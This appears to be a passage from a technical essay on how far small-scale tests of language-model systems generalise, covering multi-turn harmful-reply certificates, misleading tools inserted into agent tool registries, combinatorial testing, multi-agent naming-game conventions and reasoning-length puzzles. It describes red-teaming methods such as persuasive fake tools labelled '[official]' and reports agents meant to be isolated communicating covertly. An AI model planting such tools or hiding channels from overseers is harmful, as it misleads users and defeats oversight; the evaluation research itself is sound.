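| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.1 to 49.8% | 47.2 to 75.3% |

Under another rule, the median lower bound for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime reached 72 percent.

Fifty conversations are enough for such an interval even though there may be 10^10 possible sequences, because its width depends on the number of samples, not the number of possible sequences. But 50 samples can't establish that harmful replies are rare. Even if none of the 50 conversations contained a harmful reply, the upper bound would be 7.1 percent. Reducing it to one in a million would take about 3.7 million conversations with no harmful replies.

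The certificate covers only conversations drawn from this graph by the stated rule. It gives the average risk over random sequences, so a low upper bound doesn't rule out a particular sequence that always leads to harm. A user who knew that sequence could choose it. The interval also doesn't account for errors in GPT-4o's judgements.

### A longer history or just more chances?

Wang and colleagues repeated their test on one scenario with conversations of one to nine questions. The bounds generally rose as conversations got longer for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude. They changed little for gpt-oss and for Mistral Large, whose risk was already high after one question.

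One is that a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. If each reply has an independent probability q of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful reply in k turns is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) applies this formula to repeated replies to a single prompt. With q = 2 percent, the probability of at least one failure is about 10 percent after five turns and 33 percent after twenty. Each failure could have occurred in a one-turn conversation, so testing one-turn conversations would be enough if the tester sampled enough replies.

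The other explanation is that some failures depend on earlier turns. A model may give a harmful reply only because of what came before, or every reply may be acceptable alone while the conversation as a whole provides something dangerous. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this conversational risk accumulation and points out that filters that judge each exchange separately can miss it. One-turn tests would not reveal such a failure, however many were run.

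Wang and colleagues' comparison with single questions doesn't settle which explanation is right. They asked each of the 100 questions alone and calculated the share that led to a harmful reply. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower bound for conversations exceeded this share by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 tests. But a conversation contains five questions. If 10 percent of single questions led to a harmful reply, five independent questions would lead to at least one 41 percent of the time, even if history had no effect. The paper also shows cases in which a model refused a question alone but answered it in a conversation. These suggest that history matters, but one refusal and one answer are weak evidence because replies vary between runs.

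A better control would ask each of the five questions in a fresh conversation, then count how often at least one of the five replies is harmful. Both versions give the model five chances, so any consistent difference must come from the conversation history. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly compares several independent answers to a problem with several answers written with the earlier ones in view. This control can't detect replies that are dangerous only in combination, so someone has to judge the conversation as a whole to find those. It also doesn't work for questions that make no sense alone, such as "What is its population?"

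More chances to fail can't explain the drop on the split tasks. Laban and colleagues counted a conversation as successful if any answer in it was correct, so extra turns gave the model more chances to succeed. They also tested adding a final message that said the earlier answers were wrong and repeated all the pieces. This raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 for the same pieces in a fresh conversation. Out of 100 split conversations, about 41 failed, and the model succeeded in 17 or 18 of those after the final message. In fresh conversations it would have succeeded on at least 32 of the 41, even if all of its roughly 9 failures per 100 were among them. The earlier turns apparently made the model worse at using a message that contained everything it needed.

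Li and colleagues tested how much of this effect comes from the model's own replies. They replayed the user's messages from 2,973 finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and scored only the model's new final answer. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, far less than the 13.7 to 22.4 points lost through splitting. Most of the loss therefore remained, perhaps because the user's information was still spread over several messages.

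The effect varied widely between tasks. Removing the replies raised scores by 22.3 points for calls to other programs but lowered them by 13.3 points for Python functions, probably because earlier drafts of the code were useful. To check whether the shorter text explained the improvement, the researchers took 264 conversations and repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Scores improved by 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 points with the short replacement, so the content of the replies mattered and not just their length.

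In 237 conversations where splitting had lowered the score, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite all the later ones. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7 percent of these conversations. Each conversation had about six chances to improve, so some of the improvements were probably luck. When the researchers ran 60 of the most influential replacements three times, only 43 had the same kind of effect each time. The distance between the replaced reply and the end of the conversation made almost no difference to the effect, so a checker can't save work by testing only the last few turns.

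## Number of tools and tool calls

Between a user's message and the reply, an agent may search the web, read several files and send an email, so a limit on turns doesn't limit the length of its trajectory. A limit on tools seems a natural addition, but "number of tools" can mean three different things:

- the number of tools offered, meaning those the agent can choose from
- the number of calls the agent makes, including repeated calls to the same tool
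- the number of distinct tools that have to act together to cause a failure

The number of tools an agent has can differ widely from the number of calls it makes. An agent with 300 tools may answer a question with a single call, while an agent with only a command line may make hundreds. If an agent can read private mail and post on a public website, leaking a secret may require both tools, however many others it has.

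### Counting trajectories

Suppose an agent has four tools, and each accepts one of ten arguments and returns one of ten results. Each call then has 4 × 10 × 10 = 400 possible combinations of tool, argument and result, so there are 400^3, or 6.4 × 10^7, possible trajectories of three calls. Enumerating them is feasible, since at one second per call, a thousand copies of the agent could run them all in about two days.

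A tester may need far fewer runs, because the model chooses the tool and the argument, and only the result comes from outside. If the model always made the same choice after the same text, a given request could lead to at most 10^3 = 1,000 trajectories, one for each sequence of results.

If one tool is a search engine that accepts any query of 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows about 10^106 queries. A single call then has about 10^107 possible outcomes, more than forty calls had in the original example. If the tool also returns a web page of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^5301 possible pages. One free-text field therefore affects the number of outcomes more than any reasonable limit on the number of calls does.

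The model writes the queries, so a checker like BEAVER could concentrate on the most likely ones. This approach is less suited to web pages, because anyone can publish one and an attacker may choose a very unusual text.

The count of 400 is realistic only if the software enforces it. A booking tool might accept only the names of ten meeting rooms and return only "booked" or "taken". If the tool also returns a comment from the room's manager, the limit no longer holds.

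### Certifying the choice of a tool

Even the list of available tools contains free text. An agent chooses a tool by reading its name and description, which outsiders write if the tool comes from an open registry (a public catalogue of tools). In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) measured how often an agent still chooses a suitable tool when outsiders add misleading ones. They note that tool descriptions have no natural perturbation radius, so they tested a sample of new tools.

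Their standard test starts with 300 tools from a public benchmark and a user request, such as booking a meeting room. Each round has three steps:

1. A language model called the generator writes five new tools, which join the 300. They have names and descriptions but no working program behind them.
2. A search program lists the ten tools whose descriptions best match the request.
3. The language model being tested picks one tool from the list.

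In the next round, the generator receives the agent's choice and writes five more persuasive tools to replace the previous five. For some kinds of test, a fixed program also adds labels such as "v2" or "[official]". A trial has up to ten rounds and counts as a success only if the agent picks a suitable tool in every round.

Yeon and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each kind of misleading tool and used the Clopper–Pearson method, as Wang and colleagues did for conversations. The table shows the 95 percent confidence upper bounds on the success rate for Llama-3.1-8B.

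| Inserted tools | None | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive tools that don't do the job | 81% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Near-duplicates of a suitable tool | 81% | 55% | 33% | 20% |
| Tools that demand administrator rights | 81% | 77% | 70% | 65% |
| Tools with warnings that provoke a refusal | 81% | 79% | 76% | 73% |

In one trial, the agent had to book a room. The generator produced an entry named "TimeBridge Pro [official]", described as a verified, enterprise-grade booking solution. The agent picked this empty entry over the real booking tool in nine of ten rounds.

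With persuasive tools, about 180 of the 1,000 trials succeeded. The certificate therefore shows a weakness, since the true success rate under these conditions is very unlikely to exceed 20 percent. To show that an agent is reliable, a developer would need a lower bound on the success rate, which would be about 16 percent here. According to *CAGE* (2026), the first version of the paper did report lower bounds, and called the method ToolCert.

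The first column of the table covers a single choice and the last covers ten in a row, so extra chances to fail could explain part of the drop, though probably only a small part. With tools that provoke a refusal, ten rounds lowered the bound by only eight points, which suggests that the agent's ordinary errors tend to recur on the same requests. Feedback made a larger difference. When the generator revised its persuasive tools without learning what the agent had picked, the bound was 37 percent, compared with 20 percent when it did learn this.

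The results for near-duplicates are harder to interpret. Yeon and colleagues report that the correct tool dropped off the list of ten within ten rounds in 89 percent of trials, and in one of their examples duplicates fill all ten places by the fifth round. But if five new tools replace the previous five, they can fill at most half of the list.

The number of tools the agent could choose from had little effect. In a second collection of tools, increasing the pool from 100 to 500 lowered the bound for persuasive tools from 22 to 16 percent, and lengthening the list from 5 to 15 lowered it from 23 to 17 percent. The number of misleading tools mattered more. In the first collection, the bound was 39 percent with one misleading tool inserted per round, 20 percent with five and 9 percent with ten. Testing with one misleading tool therefore shows the weakness but underestimates it, as testing with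 two-turn conversations does.

The agent also failed when the right tool was on the list. Always including a suitable tool raised the bound only to 43 percent. None of the five defences the researchers tried raised it above 30 percent for persuasive tools.

These figures depend on the generator, and a better one could lower them further. The four main models were also small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers reused persuasive tools written against the smaller models, and the bounds were between 40 and 55 percent.

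### When a failure needs several factors

Yeon and colleagues tested one choice at a time, so their certificate does not cover failures caused by using several tools together. Software testers look for such failures with combinatorial interaction testing. They describe a system as a list of factors, each with a few possible values, and count a failure as small if it depends on particular values of only a few factors.

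A set of tests has t-way coverage if, for every group of t factors, every combination of their values occurs in at least one test. A covering array is such a set written as a table, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. It resembles the covering designs for pixels, except that each row is a single run of the system rather than a proof about many inputs.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a word processor with ten text effects, such as bold and underline. Each effect can be on or off, which makes 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. The guide's covering array has only 13 tests, but they include all eight on-off settings of any three effects.

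So few tests are enough because each one covers many groups of three. In slides about the same example, NIST (2016) counts 120 ways to choose three of the ten effects. Each group has eight possible settings, so there are 960 to cover. One test fixes all ten effects and so covers one setting for each of the 120 groups, which means at least 8 tests are needed.

For n factors with v values each, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to

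v^t × log n.

A calculation with random tests shows where the logarithm comes from. A random test has a one-in-eight chance of containing a particular setting of three on-off factors, so m random tests all miss it with probability (7/8)^m. With ten factors, the average number of missed settings is 960 × (7/8)^m, which falls below 1 at m = 52, so at least one set of 52 tests must miss nothing. Designing the tests carefully reduces the number needed to 13.

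With 20 factors, there are 9,120 settings to cover, almost ten times as many. But each additional random test covers an eighth of the remaining settings on average, so 69 tests are enough. For 300 factors, 131 tests are enough, although the factors have about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

A tester could therefore treat each of Yeon and colleagues' 300 tools as a factor that is either available or not. With 131 suitable selections of tools, any three tools would be available together in at least one test. The agent might still not use all three, because the tester controls only which tools it is offered.

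Adding values increases the number of tests needed far more than adding factors does. Three factors with ten values each need at least 1,000 tests for three-way coverage, and six such factors need at least a million for six-way coverage. A free-text field treated as a factor with 10^106 values would make even two-way coverage impossible.

The method relies on what Kuhn and colleagues call the interaction rule, which resembles the small-scope hypothesis. Most failures depend on one or two factors, and progressively fewer depend on three or more. In a NASA database system, 67 percent of failures depended on one factor, 93 percent on at most two, and 98 percent on at most three. No failure in the systems they studied depended on more than six factors, and NIST's later web page *Combinatorial testing* reports that none has been found since. This record has the same bias as Alloy's case studies.

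### Tests on language models

*TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing of neural networks relies on the same assumption about small interactions. Some evidence shows that testing one factor at a time is not enough. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) varied a programming prompt's required output format, the role it assigned to the model, and how urgent the request sounded. Some of these constraints were harmless or even helpful alone but made the results much worse when combined.

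In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025), Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues applied the method to the order of answers in multiple-choice questions. Four answers can appear in 24 orders, but six are enough to put any three answers in every possible sequence. The benefit is modest, since a tester could easily run all 24. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on eight subjects and found questions for which at least half of the reordered versions changed the model's answer.

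In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) ran every combination, so their results show how many failures a covering array misses. They tested four models that answer questions about pictures, each with up to 8 billion parameters. They altered each picture in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each alteration had four strengths, giving 20 × 20 = 400 combinations of an altered picture with an altered question.

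The researchers then selected the questions that a model answered correctly both in the original form and when only the picture or only the wording had changed. The two Qwen models got 26 and 29 percent of these questions wrong under at least one of the 400 combinations.

A covering array for this test has four factors, the type and strength of each alteration, and needs 25 tests to cover every pair of values. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions that different sets of 25 tests found.

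| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array (average of 64 designs) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays did better than random choice but missed more than 40 percent of the vulnerable questions. On average, each vulnerable question failed under only about seven of the 400 combinations, and these failures often required particular values of all four factors. Choosing combinations based on other models' earlier failures worked better than systematic coverage.

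### Choosing the factors

Wan and Wang's test also shows that the number of factors in a failure depends on how the tester describes it. A tester could treat the altered picture and the altered question as two factors, each with 20 values. Two-way coverage would then require all 400 combinations. If a model fails on a particular blurred picture with a particular misspelled question, the failure involves two factors in this description and four in Wan and Wang's. The covering array saves tests only because its designers split the factors in a way that makes many failures involve more of them.

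Testers also choose the values. A text effect in a word processor is either on or off, but "typing errors at strength 2" covers many possible misspellings, and Wan and Wang used one per question. To preserve the question's meaning, their program never edits negations, numbers or words of fewer than four characters. The test therefore cannot find a failure caused by a mistyped number, however high its coverage.

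Agents make the choice harder. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that an agent's inputs, possible actions and objectives may not be stable enough for combinatorial designs, which need a range of behaviour that testers can divide into classes or describe with parameters.

Some methods for testing agents measure coverage without considering combinations. *AgentAssay* (2026) calculates five separate shares, such as the share of intended language models that the tests used, and combines them into one score. Trying each tool and each model at least once can still leave most pairs of tool and model untested. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) generates new tests to find cases of unsafe tool use that rules drawn from existing benchmarks don't cover. It found more such cases as the number of tests grew from 10 to 100, but with diminishing returns,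 and it describes complete coverage as unattainable in practice.

A tester could give an agent's search results three values: a useful page, an irrelevant page, and a page with hidden instructions. A covering array would combine these values efficiently with the other factors, but three sample pages would stand in for all 10^5301 possible pages. Such a list can easily omit something important. When Yeon and colleagues left out labels such as "[official]" and the parameter lists copied from real tools, the bound for persuasive tools rose from 20 to 33 percent. A tester who hadn't thought to make such details a factor could achieve six-way coverage of the other factors without testing the effect of those details.

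## Number of agents

An agent can receive messages from other agents as well as results from tools. In some systems, one agent plans the work and several others carry it out. The number of agents in such systems is another possible measure of an instance's size.

### Counting who can message whom

A group of n agents has n(n − 1) pairs of sender and receiver. Each pair either has a channel or doesn't, so 2^(n(n−1)) networks are possible. If the agents are interchangeable, networks that differ only in the agents' names count as one. *Number of unlabeled simple digraphs with n nodes*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists how many networks remain.

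| Agents | Possible networks | If the agents are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 64 | 16 |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 9,608 |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 3.4 × 10^20 |

Alloy saves work in the same way through symmetry breaking. This saving is also possible with agents that are copies of one model with the same prompt, but not with tokens. At one second per network, testing all the networks of five agents would take 12 days. Testing only the 9,608 that are distinct when the agents are interchangeable would take less than three hours.

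The reduction is smaller when the agents differ. If one of the five is a coordinator with its own prompt, only the other four are interchangeable, and at least 43,691 networks remain. If all five have different roles, the full million remain. Different memories also make agents distinct, and names in the prompts can too, because a model may respond differently to "Alice" and "Bob".

Computer scientists have proved that, for some systems of identical processes with simple rules, checking the system with a few copies is enough to verify it for any number of copies. Those proofs don't cover agents whose replies can depend on everything in a long prompt.

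As with turns and tool calls, a limit on the number of agents doesn't limit what they write, so a check has to limit the messages too.

### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, limited each message to one name from a short list. Each group consisted of copies of one model, usually 24. They played the naming game, which repeats these steps:

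1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, the permitted names in random order, and a record of its last five interactions.
3. Each picks a name without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise both lose 50.
5. The software adds the result to both agents' records and picks the next pair.

The names were usually single letters. The prompt described a game with one other player and didn't mention a group. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. With every model, all the agents in a group eventually used the same name, and Llama 3 agents did so even in groups of 200.

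This result could not have appeared with two agents, because the game directly rewards a pair for agreeing. Three is the smallest group in which one pair can agree without the whole group agreeing.

### A bias that appears through interaction

Some of the groups' preferences were already visible in a single agent. When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they strongly favoured "A" from the start, and their groups settled on it.

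Other preferences appeared only after the first choice. With Q and M as the only options, none of the four models had a statistically significant preference at first. Llama 3.1, for example, picked M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials. Yet all 40 Llama 3.1 groups settled on M, as did all 40 Llama 3 groups and 36 of 40 Llama 2 groups. So did 26 of 40 Claude groups, which is weak evidence of a bias, since a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 8 percent of the time.

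Llama 3.1's bias comes from how it responds to its record. It nearly always repeats the name after a match and switches to its partner's name after a mismatch. But after two mismatches, its choice depends on which letter it played first. An agent that played M and then Q chooses M next 85 percent of the time, while one that played Q and then M chooses Q only 45 percent of the time.

From these figures we can estimate what two agents would do if they played only each other. About half of the pairs disagree at first. Usually both agents then switch, so they disagree again. On the third attempt, the probability that both choose M is 0.55 × 0.85, or 47 percent, and that both choose Q is 0.45 × 0.15, or 7 percent. If agreements last and the pairs that still disagree eventually split in the same ratio, about two thirds of all pairs end up with M.

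A few hundred pairs would therefore reveal the bias, but they would not show that groups of 24 choose M every time. A tester could find the bias even with one agent by writing its record by hand, since only 16 records of two interactions are possible.

### How the result changes with group size

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) enumerated every record an agent could have in a later study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. With two words and up to five remembered interactions, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible records. For each record, they stored the probability that a model would choose each word. Simulated agents could then look up these probabilities instead of running the network, which made very large groups practical to simulate.

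They did this for four models and 11 pairs of words, many of them related to stereotypes. The group size at which a result appeared varied enormously:

- With "short" and "tall", Llama 3.1 groups always chose the same word even with only two agents.
- With "straight" and "gay", a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".
- With "Black" and "White", chance still affected which word Qwen groups chose until they had about 10,000 agents.
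- With "old" and "young", and with "less" and "more", Llama 3.1 groups became less likely to agree on any word once they passed a certain size.

Testing groups of two or three would give the wrong prediction for "straight" and "gay", and would miss that large groups fail to agree. These results are evidence against relying on a small scope for the number of agents.

Very large groups are easier to predict because chance differences between agents average out. Flint and colleagues used an equation that tracks only the share of agents with each record. Simulations matched the equation when the group was larger than a threshold, which depended on the model and the words. Above that threshold, adding more agents no longer changed the outcome, so a tester could learn about all larger groups from one group above it. But this applies to identical agents that meet at random, and the thresholds ranged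 from 2 to about 10,000 agents.

### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents it takes to change an established name. They started with groups that agreed on one letter and made some agents always play the other. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to make the rest switch.

| Model | Group size | To replace M with Q | To replace Q with M |
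|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. The figures are rough because each comes from ten runs, or three for Llama 3.

A group of three could show that one committed agent can win over two others, but not that one in 48 is enough, because one agent is a third of the group. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that the required share approaches a fixed value as groups grow, so measurements in large groups better predict the share required in still larger ones.

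The required share also depends on which agents can interact with each other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the stored probabilities to simulate groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents on four types of network. In one type, a few agents, called hubs, had far more connections than the rest. With 10,000 agents on this network, the median share needed to overturn a convention was 3 percent if the committed agents were hubs, 16 percent if placed at random, and 35 percent if they had the fewest connections.

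The same word won on every network in 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair. In one exception, groups of 10,000 GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" rather than "he" when any two agents could meet, but "he" won 95 percent of the time when each agent had only four fixed partners.

Researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the possible networks. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) used eight networks of 16 agents, although there are about 10^36 ways to connect 16 agents with two-way links. Passaro and colleagues generated up to 200 random networks of each type and size. This sample supports conclusions about typical networks of those types but could miss an unusual network that behaves differently.

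### Criticism and later tests

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made two objections to the original experiment. First, they pointed to a rule in its code that makes agents keep only the matching name after a success, which makes later matches more likely. Second, they argued that the models might be repeating what they had learned about such games in training. When they gave 14 models the rules, most identified the game as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move.

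In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that every model they asked described the game as having one partner, not a group. If agents simply kept the first name that worked, different pairs would keep different names, and the group would stay divided. Knowledge of the game also doesn't explain why agents prefer M to Q.

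The reply defends the rule about matching names as a standard part of the game. The later simulations by Flint and colleagues are stronger evidence on this point, because their agents remember the last five interactions whether or not the names matched, and groups still usually agree. The second objection matters more to researchers who use agents as substitutes for people than to those testing the agents themselves, since a bias can cause harm whether it comes from interaction or from training data.

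In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the game with 24 agents for each of 12 open models. For ten of the models, the agents usually formed a convention. In these runs, all agents saw the names in the same order, which helped them agree. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the order separately for each agent, seven of the eight models tested still reached agreement in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long.

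The share of committed agents needed to overturn a group's convention again varied widely. Among nine models, 20 percent was enough for two, 30 percent for another two and 40 percent for three, while groups of the other two kept their convention even at 40 percent. Small changes to the prompt could matter even more. Presenting an agent's persona as a table instead of a sentence reduced the share of Phi-3 groups that formed a convention from 90 percent to zero.

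In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), one agent proposes a word and the other answers yes or no. Groups of 50 to 150 agents generally reached agreement, but with one model at a very low temperature, 150 agents still used several words when the run ended. In the classical version, which uses simple programs instead of language models, the number of interactions needed to reach agreement grows with the 3/2 power of the group size. Tripling the group requires about five times as many interactions, so a check that allows more agents also has to allow longer runs.

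### Group size in other tasks

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly choose between two opinions after seeing what everyone else in the group thinks. For some questions, a group of 50 that started evenly divided always came to favour one opinion, but a group that started with 90 percent holding the other opinion almost always kept it. In one test, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion. The original 50 adopted that opinion and kept it after the 35 were removed.

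Measuring how strongly an individual agent followed a reported majority made it possible to predict which groups would get stuck. As with the handwritten records in the naming game, a tester can replace the other agents with text. The instance then has only one agent but a longer prompt, and the tester has to know which messages to include.

The effect of group size also depends on the task. In a reasoning task in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), groups of three and five agents improved by nearly the same amount through discussion, so testing three would have been enough to predict the result for five. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that larger groups did worse in a guessing game where agents received feedback only on the group's combined result. *CollabSim* (2026) reports that larger groups had less shared understanding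 in one task and more in another, where the agents increasingly agreed that it was safer not to cooperate.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Llama-3-70B agents stopped reaching agreement in groups larger than about 50, even though they could see everyone's opinion. More capable models still agreed in groups of around 1,000. A group large enough to reveal this failure in one model may therefore be too small to reveal it in another.

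### When separate runs are not separate

Testers choose how many agents to start but may not control how many interact. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another. A test that appears to have 1,200 instances with one agent each can therefore be a single instance with 1,200 agents.

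Agents may pass messages through any storage that one can write to and another can read. To enforce a limit on the number of agents, a tester therefore has to check the surrounding software as well as the channels intended for communication.

Hidden communication between agents can also invalidate a statistical certificate. If 1,200 independent runs produce no failures, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0 to 0.3 percent for the failure rate. If the agents can influence one another, the runs may amount to a single observation, for which the method gives an interval of 0 to 97.5 percent.

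## Number of reasoning steps and length of task

A single agent with a short prompt can still face a long task. "Long" may refer to the size of the problem, the amount of reasoning the model writes before it answers, or the time a person would need. The same tasks rank differently on these three measures, and a tester can't set all three in advance.

### Puzzle size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. They chose four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

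Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The player has to move the other n − 1 disks to the spare peg before moving the largest, then move them all back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one. Three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023, although the two prompts are almost the same length.

With the usual start and goal, the Tower of Hanoi has exactly one puzzle for each number of disks, so there are only ten puzzles to check up to ten disks. Even if the start and goal could be any legal arrangement, ten disks would allow only 3^10 = 59,049 arrangements and about 3.5 billion start-goal pairs. But a model can reply to the same puzzle in many ways. Shojaee and colleagues sampled 25 replies for each size, with a budget of 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator.

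The accuracy of all the reasoning models declined gradually as the puzzles grew, then fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2 percent of its attempts and collapsed at nine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost perfectly, so a test that stopped there would have missed the collapse.

The number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With three pairs, the solution takes 11 moves, and Claude went wrong after about four, yet it could list the 31 moves for Tower of Hanoi with five disks. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few in training. The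 researchers use size only to compare instances of the same puzzle.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, argued that the experiments' design explained the collapse. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three people isn't enough for six or more pairs. The models had scored zero on them anyway. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles from a revised version and pointed out that most of the failures began at three pairs.

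Lawsen's other main objection is that long answers exceed the token budget. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes 41,000 tokens and fits, but the one for 13 takes 82,000 and doesn't. The revised version leaves out everything above 12 disks. Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed well before that size, and suggests that they stopped early by choice. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the list too long.

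Stopping early can't explain wrong moves in the middle of a list, though. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

A small, constant error rate could produce a sharp drop in success as tasks get longer, but the reported errors don't fit a constant rate. If each move independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, a model gets through 31 moves 73 percent of the time, 255 moves 8 percent of the time and 1,023 moves almost never. However, one error every 40 moves would spoil more than half of the five-disk solutions, which take 31 moves, and Claude got nearly all of those right. Running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes random sampling errors, didn't help either, as it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine.

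Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, the models nearly always succeeded using under 5,000 tokens, although the solution has 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs probably appear in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. They had also given models the algorithm in the prompt, and accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks.

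These results are compatible because a model can find a correct method and still make mistakes when it applies the method 255 times. A checker therefore can't use the number of disks alone to decide whether an instance is a counterexample. The 15-disk puzzle can be a counterexample to the property "lists every move correctly" but not to the property "finds a correct method".

The tested models date from early 2025. By METR's measure, the length of software tasks that models can complete has since grown from about an hour to as much as 27 hours. We can therefore infer little about the models of late 2026 from the problem sizes at which the tested models collapsed.

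### Reasoning length

A tester sets the number of disks, but the model largely determines how much it reasons. Shojaee and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens rose with puzzle size until shortly before accuracy collapsed, then fell, even though most runs were far below the token limit. A very large puzzle can therefore lead to less reasoning than a medium one, so a check restricted to short reasoning would include some of the hardest puzzles along with the easiest.

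A tester can cap the length of a model's reasoning. *s1* (2025), which studies ways to lengthen or shorten reasoning, measures how well a method controls length by the share of runs that stay between a set minimum and maximum. It sets only the maximum in most of its experiments.

But a cap doesn't give the tester a list of instances. The tester can only find out which prompts lead to 1,000 tokens of reasoning, for example, by running the model on them. Even then, the same prompt may lead to 800 tokens in one run and 3,000 in the next.

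The way the software enforces the cap also affects whether results hold under a higher one. Suppose it cuts off the reasoning at 4,000 tokens and the prompt doesn't mention the limit. Runs that end before the cutoff are unaffected by it, so their results also hold under a higher cap. If the prompt instead states the budget, changing the budget changes the prompt, and the model may reason differently from the first token. Results for a small budget then need not hold for a larger one, whereas in Alloy a larger scope always includes the smaller ones.

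### Longer reasoning or harder questions?

Models' answers are often less accurate when their reasoning is longer, but this may be because they reason longer about harder questions. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 90 percent right, and 10,000 tokens on hard ones and gets 40 percent right. Limiting it to 1,000 tokens on the hard questions might reduce its accuracy on them to 10 percent. To measure the effect of length, researchers have to compare different amounts of reasoning on the same questions.

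*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), by Gema and colleagues, did this with tasks on which more reasoning makes the answers worse. In one group of tasks, the model has to count a few objects while ignoring irrelevant details. For example, it might be told that a person has an apple and an orange, given a probability about the apple's variety, and asked how many fruits the person has. In some tests the researchers set different reasoning budgets, and in others they let the model choose how long to reason and compared its shorter and longer replies to the same question. With more reasoning, Claude models were increasingly distracted by the irrelevant details. OpenAI's reasoning models were less distracted but tended to mistake a question for a well-known problem that it resembled.

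Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to show that more reasoning can make a model do worse, so the results don't indicate how common this effect is. But even one such task shows that a tester can't assume a model will do at least as well with a large reasoning budget as it did with a small one.

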